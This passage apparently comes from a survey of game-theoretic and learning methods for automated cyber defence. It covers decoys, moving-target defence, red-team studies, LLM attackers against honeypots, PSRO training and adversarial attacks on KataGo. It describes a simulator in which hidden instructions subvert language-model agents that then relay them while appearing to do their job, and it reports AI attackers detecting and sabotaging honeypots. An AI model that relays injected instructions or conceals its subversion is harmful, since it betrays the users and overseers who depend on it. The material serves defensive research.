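
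Attackers can test for decoys, for example by timing certain instructions that run more slowly on the virtual machines that often host them. Suppose a test exposes half the decoys and never flags a real host. The attacker skips the exposed ones, so an attack on a randomly chosen host that passes is profitable only if

4(1 − d) − 6 × 0.5d = 4 − 7d

is positive, and the share of decoys must rise to 4/7, or about 57%. Better tests quickly make deterrence expensive.

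| Decoys the test exposes | Share of decoys needed | Decoys needed beside 50 real hosts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 34 |
| Half | 57% | 67 |
| 90% | 87% | 334 |

False alarms help the defender. If the test that exposes half the decoys also flags a fifth of the real hosts as decoys, the share of decoys the defender needs falls to 52%. The defender can therefore gain by making some real machines look like decoys.

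Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, work out how far to take this. In their model, the attacker has a detector that can flag falsely presented machines. With the payoffs above, 40% decoys, and a detector that catches half of the false presentations and wrongly flags a tenth of the honest ones, the attacker would strike 90% of the real hosts and half of the decoys if the defender presented every machine as real. This is not an equilibrium, because the defender would do better to disguise real hosts as decoys. In equilibrium, the defender misrepresents 64% of the machines of each kind, and the attacker strikes 64% of the real hosts and 36% of the decoys.

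The detector's errors also affect how honest the defender is. If mistaking a decoy for a real machine harms the attacker as much as the reverse mistake, the defender is encouraged to lie when the detector's rate of missed lies is higher than its false-alarm rate, and to be honest when it is lower. In numerical experiments, the attacker did best when the two error rates were equal. The defender sometimes gained from a more accurate detector, but nobody has proved in general when this happens.

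### Moving the target

Besides using decoys to mislead an attacker, a defender can use moving-target defence, which changes network addresses, software or other settings at intervals so that what the attacker has learned about the network goes out of date. Each change also interrupts the defender's own work, so the defender has to weigh that disruption against the extra time an attacker gets if the settings stay the same.

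Suppose an intruder needs ten hours on average to get in after each change, and is equally likely to succeed in any hour. It then does damage worth 1 an hour until the next change, which throws it out and costs the defender 2. If the defender makes a change every T hours, its average cost per hour is

[2 + T − 10(1 − e^(−T/10))] / T.

The hourly loss is lowest, at 0.56, when the configuration changes about every eight hours. It is 0.70 with daily changes and 1.09 with changes every two hours, which is worse than the loss of 1 from never changing anything. Against an intruder who needs only two hours on average, no interval does better than never changing. The calculation also assumes that a change removes the intruder, but a new network address does not remove malware already running on a machine.

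The defender must also choose which configuration to switch to, and can commit to a randomized strategy as a Stackelberg leader. In 2020 Sailik Sengupta and Subbarao Kambhampati published an early reinforcement-learning method that learned how a web application should move between configurations without knowing the payoffs in advance. The method converged to a strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

### Planning when to change the deception

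Deceptions also lose their effect as attackers learn to recognise them. Yang and Zhu (2025) plan for this at two levels in *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage*. The lower level is a Markov game, in which both sides' actions affect which state comes next. Both sides see how far the intrusion has got, but only the defender knows which deception technique is active. This reverses the one-sided games used for intrusion response, where the defender had less information. The attacker holds a belief over the possible techniques and updates it after every move.

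Yang and Zhu measure a technique by its window of superiority, the stages during which the attacker's belief in the true technique stays below a threshold. Suppose that belief starts at 10% and its odds double at each stage. It rises to 18%, 31%, 47% and 64%, so with a threshold of 50% the window lasts four stages. If the attacker has confirmation bias and moves only halfway to the correct belief each time, the window lasts six stages.

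The upper level decides when to replace the current technique and which one to use next. The defender has a limited number of switches and can use each technique only once. Working backwards from the last stage, the planner compares the value of keeping the current technique with that of switching to each unused one, counting the defender's rewards only while the window is open.

In the case study, an attacker follows a five-step path from a company's web server to its critical assets, and the defender can use no deception, misleading banners, or more elaborate fake data paths. Over a 20-stage intrusion, the defender's planned value was negative if it kept any one option throughout, and positive if the planner allowed one switch. In simulations of ten-stage intrusions, with 200 runs for each strategy, the defender lost every run without deception and more than a quarter of the runs with fake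 data paths alone. It won every run with two well-timed switches. Biased attackers were easier to deceive than one who updated its beliefs correctly.

Part of this improvement is built into the model, because the defender can leave an extra switch unused, so adding one never lowers the planned value. The size of the gain depends on rewards and transition probabilities that Yang and Zhu chose. They based the form of the probabilities on the GAMBiT experiments, but did not test the planned deceptions on human attackers.

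### Professional attackers against decoys

The most detailed evidence about human attackers comes from a controlled experiment described in *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues). It was designed for professional red-teamers, who attack systems with the owners' permission to find their weaknesses. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed 123 of them. Each spent a day attacking an identical copy of a simulated network of 50 real machines. For two of the four groups, the network also held 50 decoys, which answered scans much as real machines did but resisted every exploit. The researchers told some participants, both with and without decoys, that there might be deception on the network.

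The table gives two measures of progress per person. The researchers had left several machines open to EternalBlue, a well-known Windows exploit. They counted the alerts that such attacks on real machines would have set off in an intrusion detector.

| Group | People | EternalBlue alerts on real machines | Successful exploits the person reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 3.87 | 8.4 |
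| No decoys, warning | 28 | 3.82 | 4.8 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.90 | 2.3 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 0.87 | 1.9 |

Decoys slowed the attackers. People in the decoy groups targeted 23 real machines on average, compared with 32 in the groups without decoys. More than half of their commands that included a machine's address used a decoy's address, and all of them set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. The evidence that decoys prevented theft is weaker. Valuable files left the network in 13 cases without decoys and 6 with them, a difference just short of statistical significance.

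The warning alone had no statistically significant effect, although some participants blamed their failures on decoys that did not exist, and one complained of a network "filled with deception". In signalling terms, an announcement the defender could make without deploying decoys was not enough. When decoys were present, the warning seemed to help the defender. Warned participants touched their first decoy after 12 minutes instead of 21, apparently because they went looking for the deception, and made the least progress against real machines. But only 11 of them tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned participants. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret this as slower progress, but it could also mean that some warned participants had become wary. The researchers also tested many measures and left out the comparisons that were not significant, so the finding that a warning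 strengthens decoys needs to be replicated.

Half the machines were decoys, above the 40% threshold in the earlier example, yet all the participants attacked. They had a contract to attack and lost only time when an exploit failed. The experiment therefore measures distraction and confusion, and provides little evidence about deterrence. A real intruder who fears exposure might behave differently, and would usually have more than a day.

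Red-teamers in the Tularosa study who believed in the deception were more likely to express confusion, self-doubt and frustration, according to *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021). In *The Moonraker Study*, an experiment by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, deception on the machines themselves stopped participants from completing an assigned data theft.

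### Do decoys work on AI attackers?

Decoys waste a software attacker's effort, though they may not confuse or frustrate it as they do a person. In *Perry* (2025), an attacker built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in two of ten trials without deception and in none of ten against each of three decoy strategies. An attacker that succeeds a fifth of the time would fail all ten trials about 11% of the time, so any one of these differences could be due to chance. The clearer result is that the attacker spent about 90% of its commands on decoys.

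Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, tested newer attackers on web applications with known flaws, without telling the attackers or the defender what the flaws were. Before each attack, Claude Opus 4.8 read the application's source code and planned fake pages, fake addresses and honeytokens. When a router detected a client touching one of these or attacking a spot the plan had marked as risky, it sent all of that client's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

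| Attacker and tasks | Real application compromised, no defence | With planned decoys and the router |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

Only 31 of the 40 runs behind ARTEX's first score of zero were valid, but Roh and colleagues recorded no compromise in the other nine. ARTEX's exploits still worked on the copy in 14 of the 40 tasks and 12 of the 20, so the defence diverted many attacks without making them fail. The router typically identified ARTEX within six requests and half a minute. The source-code analysis had named the vulnerable component in only 22 of 39 plans, but in several of the other cases the lures exposed the attacker.

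These results depend on keeping track of the attacker. In the experiment, each attacker had its own connection point, but a real attacker could change its address and start again as a new client. Roh and colleagues also did not test a router that only blocked the clients it identified, so it is unknown how much the copy or the lures help beyond detection.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, made such a comparison using much smaller AI models. An attacker stole records in all 20 trials when a debugging page leaked a real key. Closing the page cut this to zero, and so did replacing the key with a fake one that raised an alarm. The fake key prevented no more thefts than closing the page, but it also led to the attacker being identified and cut off in 19 of 20 trials. The defender already knew about this flaw and could close it. Deception is more useful against flaws that nobody has found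 yet, the situation Roh and colleagues simulated.

The placement of decoys also matters, because they can fail when the attacker can still reach the real target. In an exploratory run by Ghifiardi, an attacker that could reach the real key never touched the decoys beside it. Roh and colleagues cite AgentTrap, a 2026 system that uses lures but leaves the real flaw reachable, and it cut attack success only from 95.8% to 79.2%. AgentSnare also leaves the real flaw reachable, but its reported results show no real compromises on 15 tasks.

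AI agents on the defender's side can also be fooled by decoys. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the planted one instead, and the defence cut it off. As companies give such agents more routine work, contact with a decoy becomes weaker evidence of an attack.

People and AI attackers may differ most in how they respond to a warning. Roh and colleagues told their attackers to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, but ARTEX still reported planted secrets as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those reports, it had labelled something else a decoy. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret. Specific instructions work much better than a general warning. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that an AI attacker called Rouxii identified open-source honeypots correctly 97% of the time when given clues for detecting them, and 19% of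 the time without the clues. If those figures are the share of decoys a test exposes, and the test never mistakes a real host for a decoy, the defender in the earlier example would need 42 decoys beside its 50 real hosts against the uninformed attacker and 1,112 against the informed one. *Rouxii* (2026) reports that the attacker could also sabotage honeypots through flaws in their software, succeeding 67% of the time.

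A defender that revises its decoys as such an attacker learns is still mostly an idea. *When AI Meets AI* (Li, 2026) proposes a system that would infer the attacker's type from whether it avoids crude honeypots, compute an equilibrium placement of decoys and submit it to a human for approval. Li has no results yet and has not specified the payoffs.

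## Training a defender against a growing set of attackers

Potteiger and colleagues repaired KEEP by retraining it against an attacker that had learned to beat it. Several training methods automate this cycle. They keep the policies each side has produced and train each new policy against a mixture of the opponent's policies.

### Why one opponent is not enough

The game FlipIt, which Marten van Dijk, Ari Juels, Alina Oprea and Ronald Rivest published in 2013, shows how a defender can overfit to one attacker. Two players compete for a resource, such as a password or a server. Either can lose points to flip it and take control, but neither learns when the other has done so. *PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) turns the game into a training environment and adds a third action, checking who is in control. In its experiments, a game lasts 100 steps, and a player gains 1 point for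 each step in control, loses 1 for each check and loses 2 for each flip. The defender starts in control, and if both sides flip at once, the current owner keeps the resource.

If the attacker flips every fourth step, a defender that flips on exactly the same steps never loses control and finishes with 100 − 25 × 2 = 50 points. If the attacker shifts each flip one step later, the same defender holds the resource for only one step in four and finishes with about 25 − 50 = −25 points. The defender has learned the attacker's timetable, so a small change to it makes the defence worse than doing nothing.

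Cadet and colleagues trained a specialist defender against each of five scripted attackers. The specialist for the attacker that flips every fourth step scored 46.5, close to the ideal 50, but the specialists typically failed against attackers they had not trained against. Similarly, in CAGE 2, *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* found that the defender's strategy varied with the attacker's.

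Training against the attackers one after another does not solve the problem, because the defender forgets how to handle earlier ones. Cadet and colleagues tested this on the same five scripts. The defender scored 23.5 against the last attacker in the sequence, almost as much as that attacker's specialist (23.7). It scored 9.2 against the second attacker, which flips in bursts, while that attacker's specialist scored 42.0.

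In plain self-play, the attacker and defender each train against the other's latest version, and they can end up in a cycle. This happens when a third server worth 2 is added to the two worth 5 and 3, and the defender can still watch only one. If the defender watches the first server, the attacker learns to strike the second. The defender then moves to the second, the attacker returns to the first, and the defender follows. The attacker never strikes the third server, because a more valuable one is always unguarded. At equilibrium, however, the attacker strikes the third server almost half the time. A defender trained by self-play would therefore never face the attack that a competent attacker uses most often.

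The fictitious self-play that Hammar and Stadler used avoids the cycle by training each side against the average of all the opponent's past strategies. But the average gives an early, weak strategy as much weight as a recent one. The double-oracle method instead chooses the weights by solving a game.

### The double-oracle loop

Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum published the double oracle method in 2003. An oracle here is any routine that finds a best response, and each side has one.

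1. Each side starts with a small pool of strategies.
2. The algorithm computes a Nash equilibrium of the game in which both sides may use only their pools. This gives a mixed strategy for each side.
3. Each oracle searches the full game for the best response to the opponent's mixture.
4. If a best response does better than the current mixture, it joins the pool and the algorithm returns to step 2. If neither side can improve, the algorithm stops.

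In the three-server game, suppose both pools hold only the first server.

| Round | Defender can watch | Attacker can strike | Defender's loss at the pools' equilibrium | New best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | First | 0 | Attacker strikes the second and gains 3 |
| 2 | First | First, second | 3 | Defender watches the second and loses 0 |
| 3 | First, second | First, second | 1.875 | Attacker strikes the third and gains 2 |
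| 4 | First, second | All three | 2 | Defender watches the third and loses 0 |
| 5 | All three | All three | 1.935 | None |

Round 3 is the earlier two-server game, with the third server left unguarded. Striking that server gives the attacker 2, slightly more than the 1.875 from the other two. In round 4 the attacker therefore strikes it every time, so the defender needs to guard it.

In round 5 the defender makes the attacker indifferent among all three servers. If it watches them with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

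5(1 − p₁) = 3(1 − p₂) = 2(1 − p₃) = V, with p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 1.

The defender watches each server with probability 1 minus V divided by the server's value. These probabilities sum to 1, so 3 − V(1/5 + 1/3 + 1/2) = 1 and V = 60/31, or about 1.935. The defender watches the servers worth 5, 3 and 2 about 61%, 35% and 3% of the time, and the attacker strikes them about 19%, 32% and 48% of the time.

The best responses also bound how far the current mixtures are from equilibrium. In round 3, no attacker can gain more than 2 against the defender's mixture, and no defender can lose less than 1.875 against the attacker's, so the game's value must lie between 1.875 and 2. The value is 1.935, so a defender who stopped there and never watched the third server would have an exploitability of only 2 − 1.935 = 0.065.

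The loop always ends if the number of strategies is finite, because every round but the last adds at least one. In the worst case it adds them all, as it did here, but in a large game it can leave out most of them. If the network had another hundred servers worth 1 each, the attacker would gain less than 1.935 by striking any of them, so none would enter either pool. The algorithm would then solve a game with 10,609 combinations of choices using only nine of them.

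### Replacing exact answers with training

In a computer network a strategy is a whole policy, and no routine can find the exact best response to a mixture of neural networks. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses reinforcement learning to train an approximate best response. Each training episode draws an opponent from the current mixture, so the new policy learns to do well on average against that mixture. Without a payoff formula, the algorithm estimates each entry of the payoff table by playing a defender policy against an attacker policy many times and averaging the results. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) cites applications as different as allocating robots and detecting attacks that exploit the timing of a processor's cache.

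The final defence is a set of trained policies, each with a probability, and the agent draws one policy for each episode. If every trained response is within a margin ε of the best possible one, the loop ends near an equilibrium. In practice nobody can measure ε directly, because that would require the exact best response.

Each response needs its own training run, so researchers look for ways to shorten it. Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, apply the double-oracle algorithm to deep reinforcement learning for network defence and add potential-based reward shaping. This gives the learner an extra reward at each step,

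γφ(s′) − φ(s),

where φ is a score for how promising a state is, s is the old state and s′ the new one. For an attacker, φ might be the share of machines it controls. An attacker that goes from 40% to 50% to 70% of the machines then gets an immediate signal at each step, without waiting for the damage to follow. If γ is 1, the extra rewards add up to 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 whatever route the attacker took, because the intermediate scores cancel. With discounting, too, the total depends only on the first and last states, and over a long enough game the last one hardly counts. The shaping therefore speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. Rewards matter a great deal for finding good attackers. Potteiger and colleagues' attacker did well against CardiffUni only when its training rewarded each stage of the intrusion.

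Palmer and colleagues also let several learning methods supply responses, whereas the standard algorithm uses one per side. Different methods tend to learn different policies, so a defender has to withstand a wider range of opponents. The extension puts the growing number of published defenders into one game, where researchers can compare them against the same attackers.

### What the pool adds in FlipIt

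Cadet and colleagues compared several ways of training one defender against their five scripted attackers. Their method, Flip-PSRO, picks the attackers either equally often or with more weight on those that are hard to beat. One version of the method counts a game as won if the defender controls the resource for at least half of the steps, and another requires 70%. The researchers then tested the defenders against seven attacker variants with different timings.

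| Defender | Average score, five training attackers | Average score, seven new variants |
|---|---|---|
| A separate specialist for each attacker | 40.0 | – |
| Trained on one attacker after another | 23.2 | 14.2 |
| Flip-PSRO, equal weights | 25.8 | 27.2 |
| Flip-PSRO, 50% control target | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Flip-PSRO, 70% control target | 27.4 | 20.1 |

A defender trained on a mixture of attackers did better than one trained on them in sequence, and its advantage was larger on the new variants. The best hand-written defender averaged only 13.8 against the training attackers. The specialists' scores are an upper limit that a real defender could not reach, because it would have to know which attacker it faced.

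The new variants used the same scripts with different settings, so the test covers unfamiliar timing more than unfamiliar tactics. The best defender still had trouble with one variant, scoring 4.2 against an attacker that flips in bursts of six. Flip-PSRO also sets the weights by a fixed rule instead of solving for an equilibrium of the game between the pools.

The pool didn't grow in these runs either. When the researchers did add earlier versions of the defender to it, in a setting where checks cost only 0.1, the defender did worse against the scripts. It soon learned to check constantly and flip whenever it had lost control, and its earlier versions did the same, which produced a stalemate. It learned little from playing them, and they took training time from the other opponents. Cadet and colleagues expect self-play to be more useful in games with more actions.

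### Network games with both sides learning

*CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) is a simulator for running the full double-oracle loop on networks. The defender earns points for completed work and loses them for compromised machines and its own actions. Neither side sees the whole state. The game is general-sum because a scan that delays the defender's work does not benefit the attacker.

The simulation models Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign that has compromised American infrastructure since at least mid-2021. Each simulated network has ten devices and each episode lasts 30 steps. At the start, 40% of the devices in use are compromised, and the attacker also owns five machines connected to the network. The defender can clean a device, save or restore its state, upgrade software, scan for anomalies or block connections, while the attacker probes for new devices and exploits known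 flaws.

One action can target any subset of the devices. Ten devices have 1,024 subsets, even before counting the choice of what to do to each device, and ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly with so many options. The researchers' algorithm, DOAR, therefore chooses device by device. For each device, it scores the possible moves with a critic, a neural network trained to estimate the long-term value of an action. It keeps the five highest-scoring moves and draws one at random, with a bias towards higher scores. It then combines the moves chosen for each device into a joint action. The method can miss combinations of moves that work only together. Lanier and Vorobeychik accept this because the loop can progress with any better response, even if it isn't the best.

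They also gave the attacker a zero-day exploit, one that the defender does not know about. The attacker draws the exploit from a list, and the defender knows only the probabilities, as with the attacker types in Harsanyi's games. Against the attacker that DOAR trained for this game, the average payoffs were:

| Defender | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| DOAR | −32 | 612 |
| Random actions | −73 | 645 |
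| No defence | −108 | 954 |
| Scan every 7 days, full reset every 30 | −1,500 | 780 |

The scheduled defence did far worse than no defence. It lost 1,486 even when the attacker did nothing, so nearly all of its loss came from the schedule. This result depends on the penalties the researchers set for scans and resets. When they raised the value of uninterrupted work or the penalty for defensive actions, DOAR's defender defended less, and at the highest penalties it stopped defending entirely. On larger networks it scanned less because each scan covered a smaller share of the machines.

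The defender did better when it knew which exploit the attacker held, and this knowledge helped most when the list was short. A longer list helped the defender if the number of flaws in the network stayed the same, because a randomly drawn exploit was then less likely to work on any device, but it helped the attacker if the number of flaws grew with the list. The model accounts only for surprise within the list, and gives zero probability to an exploit unlike any on it.

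*A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) extends DOAR from networks of ten devices to networks of 10,000. The extended algorithm, MetaDOAR, uses a second neural network to rank the devices and then acts on only a few of them. The number selected grows with the logarithm of the network's size, from one device in a network of ten to four in a network of 10,000. MetaDOAR also stores the critic's estimates and reuses them until something changes nearby.

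Ignoring most of the network can make the response worse. A theorem shows that if leaving out devices never causes a loss of more than Δ at any single decision, the whole policy loses at most Δ/(1 − γ). With the γ of 0.99 used in the experiments, a loss of 0.01 per decision could add up to 1. The theorem assumes exact values and does not establish how large Δ is in practice.

MetaDOAR had the highest average payoff per device at every size tested. It scored 0.140 with 1,000 devices, compared with 0.070 for DOAR, and 0.010 with 10,000, compared with 0.006. Each result comes from only two random seeds, and with ten devices the error bars were almost half as large as the score. A bigger problem is that the score averages the attacker's payoff with the defender's, so a better attacker can raise it by gaining more than the defender loses. The results show that the method copes with large networks,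 but not that its defenders are hard to exploit.

### Solving a small game at every step

Nash Q-learning, which Junling Hu and Michael Wellman published in 2003, solves a game between single actions at each state, rather than between whole policies as PSRO does. For each pair of attacker and defender actions, it estimates the total future reward if both sides play an equilibrium from then on. These estimates form a payoff table like the one for the two servers, and the table's equilibrium gives each side a mixed strategy for that state.

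*Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation* (Xie, Koh and colleagues, 2025) uses neural networks to apply the idea to CAGE 2. A central critic fills in the table using both sides' observations. It values later steps using the sides' current policies, because equilibrium values are unstable early in training. A solver finds the equilibrium, and each side's network learns to imitate its half of the solution from what that side can observe. In use, each side has only its own observations, and an equilibrium computed with both sides' information is generally not an equilibrium for players who each lack some of it.

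Xie and colleagues trained both sides for 1,000 epochs and then tested the defender only against the B_line script. In episodes of 1,000 turns, the average score was −5,663, with a standard deviation of 4,350, and the attacker hit the operational server 107 times per episode. The defender lost about 5.7 points per turn, compared with 0.13 for Hammar and colleagues' tree search against the same script, though the comparison is rough because the tree search was tested in 100-turn episodes. Xie and colleagues conclude that their defender consistently outperforms a heuristic one, but they report no comparison with a heuristic defender and did not train a new attacker against the finished defender. The experiment shows that the training can be run and that scores improve over time, but it is poor evidence that the defender is robust.

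### Measuring only the payoffs that matter

As the pools grow, PSRO spends more of its time filling in the payoff table. Solving the table takes milliseconds, and each new response takes one training run. But with 14 policies on each side the table has 196 entries, and each entry needs several runs of the full simulator. Faster simulators usually leave out details that the analysis may need. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, keep the detailed simulator and run it less often.

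Their method, Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling (RWPS), simulates some entries and predicts the rest, so some entries will be wrong. The usual guarantee is that an equilibrium of the estimated table has an exploitability of at most twice the largest error anywhere in it. One bad prediction ruins that guarantee even if neither side would ever use the strategies concerned. Lanier and colleagues prove a tighter bound for the defender,

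gain from changing strategy ≤ 2 × maxᵢ Σⱼ qⱼ |errorᵢⱼ|,

where i runs over the defender's strategies, j over the attacker's, and qⱼ is the attacker's probability of playing j at the estimated equilibrium. The attacker's bound has the same form and uses the defender's probabilities. The exploitability of the pair is at most the larger of the two.

Suppose that in the three-server game a simulator gives a loss of 5.5 instead of the correct 5 when the defender watches the third server and the attacker strikes the first. The old bound on exploitability is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The new bound weights the error by the probability that the attacker strikes the first server, about 18%, so it falls to 0.18.

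An entry has no effect on the bound if neither side uses its strategy at equilibrium. Exploitability measures what one side gains by changing its strategy while the other keeps to its mixture, so at least one of the two strategies is always part of the equilibrium. If the pools have n_D and n_A strategies and the equilibrium uses s_D and s_A of them, the number of entries that matter is

n_D s_A + n_A s_D − s_D s_A.

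With the hundred extra servers, that is 103 × 3 + 103 × 3 − 9 = 609 entries out of 10,609.

The equilibrium is not known in advance, so RWPS has to estimate which entries these are. A group of small neural networks, trained on every payoff measured so far in the run, predicts the missing payoffs, and the spread of their predictions shows how uncertain each one is. RWPS then solves many versions of the table, with the missing entries drawn at random from the predictions, to see how often the equilibrium uses each strategy. The score of a missing entry is the probability that the defender uses that entry's defender strategy, times the probability that the attacker uses its attacker strategy, times the uncertainty of the predicted payoff. RWPS usually simulates the entry with the highest score, but occasionally simulates one chosen at random. The random choices are necessary because two policies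 can look alike to the networks but behave quite differently.

Lanier and colleagues first tested RWPS on artificial games whose true equilibrium they could compute. Each method could simulate only about 5% of the payoff table in each of twelve rounds. They expressed exploitability as a fraction of the payoff range.

| Method | Simulated episodes | Game with a small equilibrium | Colonel Blotto |
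|---|---|---|---|
| RWPS | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Best older search method | 256 | 0.091 | 0.222 |
| Random choice of entries | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Every entry simulated | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

In the game with a small equilibrium, where each side uses only two of its 21 strategies, RWPS did about as well as simulating every table entry, with a third as much simulation. In Colonel Blotto, where two sides divide soldiers among battlefields, the equilibrium uses twelve strategies on each side and 82% of the entries matter, so simulating the full table was clearly better. Across both games, the predictions accounted for 62% of the improvement over random choice, and the choice of entries accounted for the rest.

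The researchers then tested the methods in two security simulators. In CyGym, the attacker and defender each had six policies, and 11 of the 36 payoffs were still missing. RWPS reached the lowest exploitability of any method after simulating one missing payoff, while random choice and the best older search method had to simulate most of the 11 to reach it. Choosing the payoffs at random but keeping the predictions worked about as well, so most of the improvement came from the predictions.

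The other simulator models a network of language-model agents. The attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and a subverted agent can pass them on while appearing to do its job. The defender can audit, reprompt, reset or isolate agents, but the warning signs are noisy. The attacker cannot see resets, so it has to probe to find out which agents it still controls. With seven policies on each side and 13 payoffs missing, RWPS again needed one simulation, compared with four for random selection. On a third simulator, Cyberwheel, all the methods that simulated any entries tied.

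These two security tests measure exploitability only against the six or seven policies already in the opposing pool. The paper also provides a certificate that an analyst can compute without the true payoffs, by assuming that every missing entry is as favourable as possible to the player who might switch to it. This certificate also covers only the strategies in the pools.

### Attackers that the search never finds

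PSRO tests a defender only against the attackers that training produces. Suppose the attacker's oracle in the three-server game never tried the third server. The loop would stop at round 3 and report an exploitability of zero. With a third server worth 2, the error would be small, because the true figure is 0.065. If that server were worth 4, an attacker who discovered it would gain 4 every time, whereas a defender who knew about it could limit the loss to 2.55. PSRO stops when training finds no better response, even if one exists. Each attacker that researchers find therefore gives only a lower bound on exploitability. Confirming that the true figure is no higher requires an exact best response, which is feasible to compute only in small games.

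The clearest example of a strong player with an exploitable weakness is KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human professional. In work published in 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo and trained an attacker against it, as PSRO's oracle does. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although weak amateurs could beat the attacker. It won mainly by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo treated as safe until the attacker had surrounded and captured it. The attack also worked against other superhuman programs without further training. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help.

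In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested whether three defences could remove the weakness: training on hand-made examples of the ring positions, repeated rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other, and a different neural-network design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, so the repaired programs had learned to recognise particular examples rather than the general danger. The repeated rounds most closely resemble training against a growing set of attackers, and they were not enough even in a game with fixed rules, full information and a clear winner.

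Wang and colleagues' attacker could consult KataGo's neural network during training and play millions of games against it. An intruder rarely has a copy of a network's defender to practise on, unless the defender is a published agent or the intruder steals a copy. A PSRO defender can also draw from several policies, so a trick that beats one may fail against the others. But the attacker benefits from a network's hidden information, new software and far larger number of possible moves than a Go board has, and nobody has trained a network defender to anything like KataGo's level.

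A better test would freeze the finished defender and train new attackers against it, using other algorithms, other rewards and more computing time than the original loop. If the attackers' success were still rising when training ended, the reported exploitability would be too low. The published evaluations of CyGym, MetaDOAR, PoolFlip and the Nash Q-Network include no such test. Language-model attackers also provide opponents from outside the pool, and some researchers have already tested them against released defenders. A defender might also limit the damage from an unanticipated attack if it could recognise that its policy was failing and change it during the intrusion.

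## Changing the way the agent decides during an attack

When a policy starts to fail during an intrusion, there is no time to train another. Paul Théron's appendix to the NATO reference architecture proposes "decision plasticity", meaning that the agent should reorganise its decision process as circumstances and uncertainty change. In the architecture that Kott and colleagues describe, the agent usually moves from sensing through planning to action, but Théron would let doubt at any stage interrupt that order. If the agent cannot make sense of what it sees, it can search its memory for a similar pattern or point its sensors at particular objects to collect more data. Under severe stress, it skips planning and picks from a set of prepared "reflex" actions.

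In the earlier example of a vehicle with a changed system file and an unfamiliar radio transmission, the agent, if unsure, might check whether a maintenance crew replaced the radio last week. If the weapon then began to move by itself, the agent would shut down the radio without comparing plans. Théron also warns against judging each reaction separately, because one that briefly stops the malware may provoke worse retaliation.

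Théron's evidence comes from his earlier research on how people decide in dangerous situations. The appendix presents one case, a firefighter called Lieutenant A, who was caught in the gunfire when three police officers tried to kill two attacking Rottweilers. Théron divides about five seconds of the incident into two decision cycles. The lieutenant drew on more mental resources in the second, as the margin of safety shrank. One person's experience can suggest a software design, but it cannot show that software built that way would defend a network better. The case also fits the design imperfectly, since the lieutenant thought harder under pressure, whereas the proposed agent falls back on reflexes. Théron says he "posits" the model, and he leaves open when and why one component should call on another.

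In machine learning, plasticity means a neural network's capacity to keep learning from new data, and it can shrink after long training. It is independent of an agent's ability to change how it decides during an attack. A network that learns easily may still go through the same steps for every decision, and an agent whose networks are all frozen can change how it decides by switching between them.

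### Recognising the attacker and switching policy

Several entries to CAGE 2 switched between frozen networks. These hierarchical agents contain several policies, each trained against a different attacker, and a selector that estimates which attacker is present and switches to the matching policy. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* compares them with single policies and with ensembles, in which many policies vote on each action. The table gives the midpoints of the 95% confidence intervals for the scores of four entries, from 1,000 episodes of 100 turns against each attacker. A perfect score is 0.

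| Entry | Against B_line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, with a hand-written component | −13.8 | −16.6 |
| Ensemble of ensembles | −11.4 | −19.4 |
| Single policy | −17.2 | −22.9 |
| Weakest hierarchical entry against Meander | −17.4 | −57.7 |

Hierarchical agents did best on most trials, but the ensemble beat them against B_line without having to identify the attacker. The last row shows that combining a selector with specialists does not guarantee a good defender. The scores alone are not enough to determine whether the agent in that row misidentified Meander or had a poor specialist for it.

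Specialist policies are worth using only if the agent can recognise the attacker's behaviour fairly reliably. In the FlipIt game, a defender that flips in step with the attacker scores 50, but it scores −25 if the attacker's timetable shifts by one step. Suppose a general policy scores 25 against either timetable. A selector that picks the right specialist with probability a scores an average of 50a − 25(1 − a), which exceeds 25 only if a is above two thirds.

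The selector also has to keep checking which attacker it faces. RedSwitch starts as Meander and later becomes B_line, so a defender that decided early would end up with the wrong specialist. B_line and Meander are easier to tell apart than real intruders, because each follows a fixed script that the specialists' designers knew in advance.

### Learning which policy is working

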